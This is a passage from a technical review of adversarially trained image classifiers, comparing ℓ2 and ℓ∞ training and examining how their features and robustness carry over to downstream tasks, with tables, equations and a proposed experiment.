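None of these comparisons covers transformers, object detection or sharp photographs. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) includes standard Swin transformers but uses only ResNet-50 for adversarial training, and leaves robust transformers to later work. Salman and colleagues do not break down their detection results by norm. In those results, robust backbones gained at most about one point of average precision over standard ones, so any difference between the norms would probably be hard to see.

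### An experiment that could decide the question

The first stage would need no new adversarial training, because Salman and colleagues have released ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and double-width ResNet-50 models trained under both norms. They reported ℓ∞ transfer for only two of these networks and two of their 12 datasets. The first stage could test all 45 models (27 ℓ2, 15 ℓ∞ and three standard) on all 12 datasets, with one transfer procedure and one set of baselines. Five runs of each model on each dataset would take 2,700 fits per form of transfer, far fewer than the 14,400 that Utrera and colleagues ran. Thirteen of the 15 ℓ∞ models have an ℓ2 counterpart with roughly equal clean accuracy, if interpolated counterparts are included.

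This stage should include every dataset twice, once with the original images and once with copies shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged again. If ℓ2 leads because of enlargement, its lead should appear on the shrunken copies and narrow or reverse on the originals, especially for birds, cars and aircraft. A similar lead on both would count against that explanation.

The second stage would account for chance differences between source models, which requires training new ones. Four matched pairs of budgets, with three random seeds per budget, would mean training 24 robust ResNet-50s. With three attack steps, this would take as much compute as 96 standard runs. If retraining a source model typically shifts its transfer accuracy by about one point, the average difference over the four pairs would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. That is small enough to detect a lead of one point, but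 not half a point. Extra compute would be better spent on more source models than on more fine-tuning runs.

The experiment would also need a control for regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) argues that adversarial training improves transfer because it regularizes the network, not because it makes the network robust. If so, two norms might differ in transfer only because one regularizes more strongly at the chosen budget. The control would be a set of standard models trained with several strengths of ordinary regularization. If these can match the robust models' transfer, the choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ may be mostly a choice of how strongly to regularize.

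Transformers would need a separate set of runs, since public ℓ2 versions are lacking. Starting both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training from the same standard transformer would save compute and remove one source of variation.

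## What robust models learn and why it may help transfer

Adversarially trained (robust) models rely less on texture and more on shape and colour than standard models, and researchers can turn their features back into recognizable images. These findings suggest several explanations for why robust models transfer well, but nobody has yet shown that any of them is the cause. Most of the experiments used only models trained with ℓ2 perturbations, so they provide little evidence about whether the choice of norm matters.

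### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples exist because standard networks learn patterns that are real but fragile. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

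$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Standard training uses both robust and non-robust features, while adversarial training discourages the non-robust ones.

Which features are robust depends on the norm, because Δ does. A feature can be robust under one norm and fragile under the other, as in the earlier example of a single pixel and a faint pattern. The hypothesis predicts that the two norms preserve different features, but not which set transfers better.

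To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) |
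|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog is labeled "cat", the visible content of the training images would lead the network to the wrong answer at test time. The network still does far better than guessing, so it must have learned from the perturbations. In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network.

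These results explain why robust models lose accuracy on ImageNet, since those models give up features that help there. The results explain better transfer only if non-robust features are also more specific to their dataset than robust ones. Utrera and colleagues assume this, but Ilyas and colleagues did not test it, because they trained and tested on versions of the same dataset. One could test it directly by training a network on only the non-robust features of ImageNet and then transferring it.

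*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. If this is right, it supports the transfer explanation, because a source model loses little by dropping features of such narrow use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples are "bugs", blind spots in one set of weights that do not directly use any feature of the data. Adversarial training may then repair faults in the network as well as select features, and either effect could improve transfer.

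Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a simple case mathematically. The images in two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Adversarial training under ℓ2 learns the correct means but an inflated covariance,

$$\Sigma_{\text{robust}}=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the perturbation budget. The classifier weights each pixel value by its mean divided by its variance, if the values are independent. Suppose one value has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. Standard training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so a small change to the second value can flip the prediction. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. Training has barely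 changed the robust feature's weight and has cut the fragile one's by more than 90%.

The identity matrix appears because the ℓ2 norm treats all directions in pixel space alike. The theorem does not cover the ℓ∞ norm, which lacks this symmetry.

### Turning features back into images

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested whether images with nearly the same features look alike. They altered one image by gradient descent until its features matched those of a target image. With a standard ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the starting image, but with an ℓ2-robust one it looked like the target, even when the target was a random pattern or came from a class absent from the training data. The robust features therefore describe more than the training task requires. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021),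 in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained a separate network to reconstruct images from features and also got better images from robust features than from standard ones.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that small perturbations do not change what a person sees, so a network that learns to ignore them has to rely on features closer to those people use. This argument applies to any perturbation that people overlook, including small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, so it gives no reason to prefer either norm. Their paper did not measure transfer accuracy.

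Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested such reconstructions on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made each reconstruction, which they call a model metamer, by adjusting noise until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph. Participants then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and truck. People did little better than guessing on metamers from the late layers of standard networks. Every kind of adversarial training the researchers tried made the metamers easier to recognize, though still harder than photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help.

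A model may not need recognizable metamers to transfer well. Utrera and colleagues found that training with random noise improved transfer on all six target datasets, but in the Feather study, noise training did not make metamers more recognizable. The two groups trained different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that at least part of the transfer gain does not require human-like features. More robustness doesn't reliably produce more human-like features either. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and recognizability (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099).

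Feather and colleagues also found that other networks recognized the metamers of robust networks better than those of standard ones, a result that seems more relevant to transfer. They conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances, meaning differences between images that this network ignores but others do not. A target task may depend on such a difference, so removing these invariances could plausibly help, but they did not test transfer. Some variants of adversarial training helped more than others, though they do not attribute this to the norm.

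### Shapes, textures and frequencies

Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. To study this, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet by repainting ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings. This keeps the shapes but replaces the original textures.

Utrera and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on these pictures. They also transferred both models to two altered versions of Caltech-101, one reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and one with roughly the highest 14% of frequencies removed. High frequencies carry fine detail, including much of the texture.

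| Test | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized ImageNet, no fine-tuning | 11.4% | 20.1% |
| Stylized ImageNet, after fine-tuning | 36.1% | 64.2% |
| Caltech-101, low resolution | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Caltech-101, high frequencies removed | 80.7% | 85.3% |

The first row understates the difference, because the robust model is less accurate on ordinary ImageNet. It keeps about 35% of its usual accuracy on the stylized pictures, while the standard model keeps 15%. The Caltech-101 results are harder to interpret without results on the unaltered images. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, standard models usually transferred better than budget-3 models to the original Caltech-101. This fits the idea that robust models gain when fine detail is missing, but it also means a preference for shapes does not help on every dataset.

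Shape bias alone does not explain what adversarial training does. If it did, other ways of producing shape bias should improve transfer just as much, but Salman and colleagues found that a network trained on Stylized ImageNet transferred worse than robust networks on every dataset they tried. Similarly, Feather and colleagues found that training on stylized images did not make metamers any more recognizable to humans. Shape bias could still contribute, because besides changing texture, repainting the training images alters their colours and removes natural detail that a target task might need.

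Robust models seem to lose fine detail of any kind, not just texture. With frozen ResNet-50 features, training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on the texture dataset DTD, 8.4 on pet breeds and 11.3 on bird species. If the models mainly lost texture, accuracy should have fallen most on DTD, so these results are also evidence against a simple trade of texture for shape.

Neither norm targets high frequencies directly. A wave of amplitude A across a whole ImageNet-sized image has an ℓ∞ norm of A and an ℓ2 norm of about 274A, almost regardless of its frequency. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 therefore allows amplitudes up to 4/255, and an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows up to about 2.8/255. Robust models probably favour low frequencies because coarse patterns in photographs usually have more contrast than fine ones, so an attack can erase the fine ones more easily. By this reasoning, both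 norms should produce a similar bias, but Utrera and colleagues ran their texture and frequency tests only on the ℓ2 model.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training image affects a network's loss on one test image. Suppose the training image counts slightly more in the average loss, by an extra weight τ. The best network weights then shift a little, which changes the loss on the test image. The influence is the rate of that change when τ is close to zero:

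$$\text{influence}=-\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{train}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{test}})$$

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the training image more weight would lower the loss on the test image.

For example, a model might have one weight θ and a loss of (θ − x)²/2 for each data point x. Training sets θ to the mean of the data, and H is 1. If a training point lies 2 above the mean and a test point lies 3 above it, the gradients are −2 and −3, and the influence is −6. Extra weight on the training point would pull θ toward both points. If the points were on opposite sides of the mean at the same distances, the influence would be +6.

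Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned the standard and ℓ2-robust models on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, then found the most influential training images for each test image. The single most influential image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust model and 55.1% for the standard one. At least three of the top five shared the label in 77.3% of cases for the robust model and 53.8% for the standard one. The robust model's top images also tended to look more like the test image. For a test image of a blue car, the robust model's most influential image was a similar blue car, while the standard model's was a red truck.

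Utrera and colleagues take this as evidence that robust models learn from similar-looking examples, as people do, and that this partly explains their better transfer. But the features that improve transfer could also produce the label matches. In the last layer, the gradient for an image is the prediction error multiplied by the image's features, so two images with the same label and similar features tend to influence each other strongly. Any model whose features separate the target classes well should therefore produce many label matches, even if those features are not human-like. Utrera and colleagues reply that a difference of about 5 points in test accuracy is too small to explain such a large gap in label matches. This is reasonable, but accuracy is only a rough measure of how well the classes separate.

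To invert H, they kept every singular value above 10⁻²⁰. Inversion turns the smallest of these into very large numbers, so rounding errors may also affect which images rank highest. They used one target dataset and no ℓ∞ model, and the method makes no prediction about the norm.

### Two theories of transfer

In the theory of Deng and colleagues, ℓ2 training helps when signal strength varies between source tasks, and ℓ∞ training helps when the signal is sparse. The theory uses a linear network that reduces the p pixel values to r shared features, then applies a separate linear classifier for each of the T source tasks. Transfer keeps the features frozen and fits only a new classifier.

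With standard training, n images per source task and $n_{\text{target}}$ target images, the target loss exceeds the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{n_{\text{target}}}}+\sqrt{\frac{r^2p}{nT}} .$$

The first term is the error from fitting the new classifier, and the second is the error in the shared features. Adversarial training on the source tasks can reduce only the second. A robust model can therefore transfer better even if it is worse at its source tasks. ℓ2 adversarial training neglects the weak tasks, which lowers accuracy on them, but the strong tasks then give a less noisy estimate of the shared features.

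Extra target images shrink only the first term, so the theory implies that robust features should keep their advantage even with plenty of target data, as long as the features stay frozen. The large frozen-feature gains on the full CIFAR datasets are consistent with this, though the standard models' low accuracy inflates them. Utrera and colleagues found that the gains shrank as data increased, but their experiments retrained three blocks, so training could correct the features.

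The theory is a poor numerical guide to ImageNet. The bound requires n, the number of images per task, to exceed roughly pr²/T, up to an unknown constant. If each of the 1,000 classes counts as one task (T = 1,000) and there are only 10 shared features (r = 10), n must exceed about 15,000, but ImageNet has at most 1,300 images per class. Real networks are also nonlinear and need far more than 10 features.

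Terzi and colleagues assume ℓ2 perturbations throughout their information-theoretic analysis. They use a Fisher information matrix S, with one row and column per pixel value, to measure how sensitive a network's features are to changes in the image. A small perturbation δ changes the distribution of the features by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}S\,\delta$. The worst perturbation of length ε changes it by ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of S, while random noise of the same length changes it by only ε²/2 times the average eigenvalue. Adversarial training therefore suppresses the directions to which the network is most sensitive, which reduces the information about the image that the classifier can effectively use.

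This seems to conflict with the finding that robust features are easier to turn back into images. Terzi and colleagues answer that the features keep details the original classifier does not use. A new classifier for another task could use those details, which would explain better transfer.

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) provide a partial test in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*. They froze the features of robust networks and retrained the last layer on clean images from the same dataset. For ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.83% to 64.06%, but robustness fell somewhat. The features therefore contained information that the original classifier had not used, but the new classifier recovered less than a tenth of the 13 points of accuracy lost to adversarial training. The effect was much larger for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a budget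 of 4, whose accuracy rose from 27.42% to 39.56%.

Terzi and colleagues also predict that robust models gain more as the target task gets further from the source task. Their results fit this prediction, with a large gain on house numbers and a large loss on birds, which ImageNet covers well. But the house number images are also low-resolution, while the bird photographs are sharp. When Salman and colleagues shrank images without changing their subject matter, robust models overtook standard models they had trailed, which suggests that resolution matters more than subject.

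By the same argument, ℓ∞ training should more strongly suppress sensitivity spread across many pixels. That difference would mostly disappear at matched budgets if the two gradient norms are nearly proportional, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found.

### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ features compared

Carletti and colleagues, unusually, measured features under both norms, using the models that Salman and colleagues released. They found that robust networks have more feature maps (the grids of values that a convolutional layer produces) that are active almost everywhere in every image. More of these maps are also near-copies of one another, especially in larger networks. This reduces the network's effective capacity but does not seem to prevent good transfer, since the widest robust network transferred best. They plot the results for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ separately and do not compare them.

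Their colour test measured ImageNet accuracy after replacing every pixel in an image with the image's average colour, which removes all shape and texture. Guessing would score 0.1%.

| Network | Standard | ℓ2, 3 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.292% | 0.346% | 0.410% | 0.456% | 0.436% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.264% | 0.370% | 0.364% | 0.428% | 0.340% |
| ResNet-50, double width | 0.204% | 0.398% | 0.390% | 0.420% | 0.300% |

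All the robust models use average colour more than the standard ones do. At the common budgets of 3 and 4/255, the choice of norm makes little difference, with a gap of three images out of 50,000 for ResNet-50. At the larger budgets, the two bigger networks rely on colour more when trained with ℓ2, by 44 and 60 images, which is probably more than chance.

The geometry of the two norms could explain this. An ℓ2 budget of 5, spread evenly over an image, can shift its colour by only about 3.3/255, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the full 8/255. A model can therefore rely on average colour more safely under ℓ2. At the common budgets, the same reasoning predicts a smaller gap in the same direction, but ResNet-18 shows the opposite.

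Greater reliance on colour could help on CIFAR-10, where Terzi and colleagues noticed that green is associated with frogs. But it is unlikely to be the main reason that ℓ2 models transfer slightly better to small images, because in the experiments of Utrera and colleagues, the ℓ2 model led the 4/255 ℓ∞ model by about half a point on average on each CIFAR dataset and by 1.3 points on KMNIST, whose images are all greyscale.

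## Whether adversarial robustness survives transfer

Robust accuracy on the target task matters wherever someone might try to fool the classifier, because attackers can also download a public source model. How much robustness survives depends mainly on how much of the network changes during transfer and on whether the target training includes attacks. Nearly all the experiments used ℓ∞ source models and ℓ∞ attacks, so there is little evidence on whether ℓ2 robustness survives better.

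### Robustness in frozen features

In their 2019 study of robust transfer, Shafahi and colleagues first tested which layers make a network robust. They divided networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 into 17 blocks each. They reset the last few blocks to random weights and retrained only those blocks on clean images from the same dataset. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they retrained just the end of the network but dropped suddenly when they retrained more blocks, so most of the robustness comes from the features rather than the final classifier.

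Next they froze the features and trained a new last layer on clean images from a different target dataset. The last column below is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. The attack is PGD(20), with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR source models and 5/255 for the ImageNet ones.

| Source | Target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
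|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 28% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | Same half | 64.96% | 25.16% | 39% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | Other half | 58.48% | 15.86% | 27% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 22% |

Standard source models never exceeded 0.05% robust accuracy in the same tests, so some, but not all, of the robustness clearly transfers with the robust features. The ImageNet source model had 59.05% clean accuracy and about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet itself, so 46% of its correct answers stayed correct under attack. After transfer, the share was about half that. The two rows for halves of CIFAR-100 suggest that new classes are the reason, since replacing the last layer reduced robustness only slightly when the classes stayed the same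 but clearly reduced it when they were new.

Training from scratch on attacked target images gave lower clean accuracy than the frozen robust features but much higher robust accuracy, at 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100. With very few target images per class, the frozen features did better on both clean and attacked images than training on attacked target images, even when that training also started from the robust ImageNet model. They also took about a third of the compute. With more images, training on attacked images gave more robustness.

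One of Shafahi and colleagues' experiments also shows that PGD with the usual loss can overstate robustness. They replaced the linear classifier with a deeper one of up to five hidden layers. On standard features, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 6.61%, but an attack with a different loss function brought it back to 0%. The deeper classifier had fitted its training data so closely that the usual loss gave PGD almost no gradient to follow. On robust features, the deeper classifier stayed robust under both attacks.

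### How the features limit a linear classifier

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how the robustness of a linear classifier depends on the features beneath it. Write $g(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $W_k$ for the classifier's weights for class $k$, so that the score of class $k$ is $f_k(x)=W_k\cdot g(x)$. The predicted class $y$ leads class $j$ by $(W_y-W_j)\cdot g(x)$. If an attack moves the features by some vector, the lead changes by at most the length of that vector times the length of $W_y-W_j$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

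$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2<\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

For example, if a two-class model scores the predicted class 6 higher than the other class, and the difference between the two weight vectors has length 2, an attack has to move the features by at least 3 to change the prediction.

A related result covers the average loss. With cross-entropy and n images,

$$\text{attacked loss}-\text{clean loss}\ \le\ 2\,\max_k\|W_k\|_2\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 .$$

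The sum divided by n, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the average distance that the worst permitted attack moves the features. It requires no labels or trained classifier, so a practitioner can estimate it on target images before starting transfer. The bound also gives a reason to keep the classifier's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalized large weights on CIFAR-10, the gap between attacked and clean loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46 with a CIFAR-100 source model and from 4.14 to 3.57 with an ImageNet source model.

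Both results hold for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The norm only determines which perturbations δ the attack may use, while the distance between features is always Euclidean. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer either norm, though a network's sensitivity score can differ between them.

In practice the bounds are loose. Across six source-target pairs, the bound on the loss gap was 12 to 55 times the gap Nern and colleagues measured. The condition for single images is also stricter than necessary. With ImageNet as the source and Intel Image, a dataset of natural scenes, as the target, 56.2% of test images met the condition and all of these withstood the attack, but 85.3% of test images withstood it overall.

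The sensitivity score is more useful as a warning that robustness may not transfer. For a robust ImageNet model, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The model's frozen features kept nearly all their robustness on Intel Image, little on CIFAR-10 and none on Fashion-MNIST.

### When retraining the whole network keeps more

Nern and colleagues then compared three ways of adapting two ℓ∞-trained source models to clean target images: training only the last layer, training the whole network, and training the last layer first and then the whole network. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

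| Source and attack budget | Target | Last layer | Whole network | Last layer, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% | 95.0% / 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
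| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

The CIFAR-100 rows are consistent with the findings of Shafahi and colleagues. Retraining the whole network raises clean accuracy by 11 to 23 points and lowers robust accuracy every time, almost to zero on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet rows show the opposite on the two targets with small images.

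Enlargement probably explains much of this. Adversarial training makes features stable around ImageNet photographs. A 28-by-28 picture of a shirt, enlarged to 256 by 256, looks very different from those photographs, and the training objective doesn't keep features stable around it. Freezing the network therefore preserves features that were never robust on the target dataset. Retraining the network can make them less sensitive, and the score on Fashion-MNIST fell from 53.2 to 9.0.

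The ImageNet rows are also a much easier test, because their attack budget is 1/255, compared with 8/255 in the CIFAR-100 rows. The robust accuracy of 38.4% on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't mean that the fine-tuned network would withstand the 4/255 attacks common on ImageNet. Since Nern and colleagues used only robust source models for these tasks, it is unclear how much of the remaining robustness came from pretraining.

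Even so, their frozen ImageNet features did worse on CIFAR-10 than those of Shafahi and colleagues, who measured 22.66% under a budget five times as large. One possible reason is that the two attacks acted on images of different sizes. Enlarging an image from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 gives an attack 64 times as many values to change, so the same ℓ∞ budget allows a much larger total change. Results for enlarged images are hard to compare unless it is clear whether the attack was applied before or after enlargement.

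An ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget should be easier to resist on enlarged images, because enlargement increases the ℓ2 distance between classes but not the ℓ∞ distance. Nern and colleagues tested ℓ2 attacks only on a small network trained with ℓ∞ attacks on synthetic pictures of simple shapes. The attacks moved its features by 0.15 on average, compared with 3.15 for a standard network. Some stability evidently carried over from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, although features in different networks can have different scales.

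### Penalizing drift from the source features

Freezing the features keeps robustness but limits clean accuracy, and unrestricted fine-tuning does the reverse. Shafahi and colleagues looked for a compromise in lifelong learning, a field that studies how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They fine-tuned the whole network on clean target images, but added a penalty when an image's features moved away from those of the source model:

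$$\min_{w,\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(w\cdot z_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z_\theta(x)-z_{\theta^*}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $z_\theta(x)$ are the features, $\theta^*$ the source model's weights, $w$ the new last layer and λ the penalty strength. With λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large λ nearly freezes the features. Only the last layer changed during the first half of training. The results below are for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

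| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard source, frozen | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| Robust source, frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Robust source, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |

When the penalty weight λ is close to zero, the network loses nearly all its robustness. At λ = 0.005, it is as robust as with frozen features and 7.3 points more accurate on clean images. At λ = 0.0025, it comes within about a point of the frozen standard model's clean accuracy and keeps most of its robustness. The gain was smaller in a test with the two halves of CIFAR-100, where the best setting added 4.8 points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness but left the network 8 points less accurate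 than the standard model.

The penalty compares features only on clean images, so it doesn't directly stop an attack from changing those features. It seems to work because a network that reproduces the source features closely also keeps much of their robustness. It cannot add robustness that the source features lack on the target dataset, so it may help less on datasets like Fashion-MNIST, where a frozen ImageNet model was not robust at all. Shafahi and colleagues used the penalty only between CIFAR datasets, so its value for ImageNet source models is unclear.

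### Noise, blur and weather

*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* examines robustness to 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, rather than to worst-case attacks. A network can resist one without resisting the other. The paper's main measure is the share of its score on clean images that a model loses on corrupted ones.

Most of the robust networks in the study get their robustness from data augmentation rather than adversarial training. This robustness carried over to object detection when the backbone was frozen. Noise lowered a standard ResNet-50's score by 36%, but the best augmented network's by only 16%. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, however, the standard ResNet-50 was the most robust. On detection and segmentation, the augmented networks remained more robust than the standard ResNet-50, but an ordinary Swin-T, a transformer of similar size,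 did better still. The Swin-T's robustness may have survived because fine-tuning does not change a network's architecture.

The study also fine-tuned four of the ℓ2 models that Salman and colleagues released, with budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. The model with a budget of 0.1 handled corruptions best on ImageNet, but it lost the largest share of its score after full fine-tuning for detection and segmentation. The models with larger budgets lost a smaller share, but they started from lower clean scores.

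The paper concludes that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness transfer. This is a fair warning against choosing a source model by its corruption results on ImageNet, but the smaller losses at larger perturbation budgets could also mean that some stability survived. The share lost is an awkward measure because a model can lose a smaller share and still score lower on corrupted images. The experiment included no ℓ∞ models and no adversarial attacks, so it cannot settle whether ℓ2 robustness survives fine-tuning.

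### Adversarial fine-tuning on the target

Someone who needs robustness on the target task can also run attacks during fine-tuning. This again requires the extra compute of adversarial training, but on a dataset much smaller than ImageNet. It also raises the question of whether the source model still needs to be robust.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) is the broadest test so far. It combines 40 pretrained backbones, two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES), three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, for 1,440 configurations. The datasets cover aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite images, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. All fine-tuning used ten-step ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255.

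Each fine-tuned network was then tested in five ways: on clean images, on common corruptions, and against AutoAttack under ℓ∞ (4/255), ℓ2 (2) and ℓ1 (75). With six datasets, that makes 30 results per combination of backbone and loss. The main ranking gives a combination roughly one point for every other combination it beats on each result. The table lists the top-ranked of the 80 combinations for each form of fine-tuning, with their average accuracy over the 30 results.

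| Fine-tuning | Rank | Backbone and pretraining | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 50 epochs | 1 | ConvNeXt-B, standard, ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 66.0% |
| Whole network, 50 epochs | 2 | CoAtNet-2, standard, ImageNet-12k then ImageNet | TRADES | 62.5% |
| Whole network, 50 epochs | 3 | CoAtNet-2, standard, ImageNet-12k | TRADES | 62.9% |
| Whole network, 50 epochs | 9 | ConvNeXt-B, robust, ImageNet | TRADES | 55.4% |
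| Whole network, 5 epochs | 1 | ConvNeXt-T, robust, ImageNet | TRADES | 20.2% |
| Whole network, 5 epochs | 2 | ResNet-50, robust, ImageNet | ordinary | 22.0% |
| Whole network, 5 epochs | 3 | ConvNeXt-T, robust, ImageNet | ordinary | 25.8% |
| Last layer, 50 epochs | 1 | DeiT-S, robust, ImageNet | ordinary | 30.4% |
| Last layer, 50 epochs | 2 | DeiT-S, robust, ImageNet | TRADES | 23.2% |
| Last layer, 50 epochs | 3 | ConvNeXt-T, robust, ImageNet | TRADES | 25.2% |

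Robust backbones took the top four places after five epochs and the top eight when only the last layer was trained. When the whole network was fine-tuned for 50 epochs, the best robust backbone ranked ninth. However, the top backbones under the first two methods average only 20% to 30% accuracy, less than half that of the best standard backbone after full fine-tuning.

The ranking can also place poor classifiers high, so average accuracy is worth checking alongside the rank. In the last-layer results, EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, came ninth with an average accuracy of 3.3%. A classifier that gives nearly the same answer for every image is hard to fool, so it can score better than an accurate but less robust one on all three attack tests.

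Only five of the 40 backbones are robust, and the study doesn't state which norm was used to train them. It credits four (ConvNeXt-T, ConvNeXt-B, DeiT-S and ViT-B) to Singh and colleagues, who trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The fifth is a ResNet-50 from a software library that offers both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions. At most one backbone was trained with ℓ2, so the benchmark can't be used to compare the two norms for pretraining.

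The leading standard backbones were also pretrained on much more data than the robust ones, which used only ImageNet. A fairer comparison pairs each robust backbone with a standard one of the same architecture, also pretrained only on ImageNet. Each cell below gives the average accuracy of the standard backbone and then of the robust one, each using the loss that worked better for it.

| Backbone | Whole network, 50 epochs | Whole network, 5 epochs | Last layer, 50 epochs |
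|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% / 39.3% | 10.9% / 22.0% | 11.6% / 20.6% |
| DeiT-S | 28.0% / 44.0% | 18.0% / 12.7% | 9.9% / 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% / 49.0% | 18.4% / 25.8% | 14.6% / 25.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% / 55.4% | 21.4% / 11.2% | 18.7% / 11.3% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% / 30.9% | 13.9% / 9.5% | 14.5% / 5.8% |

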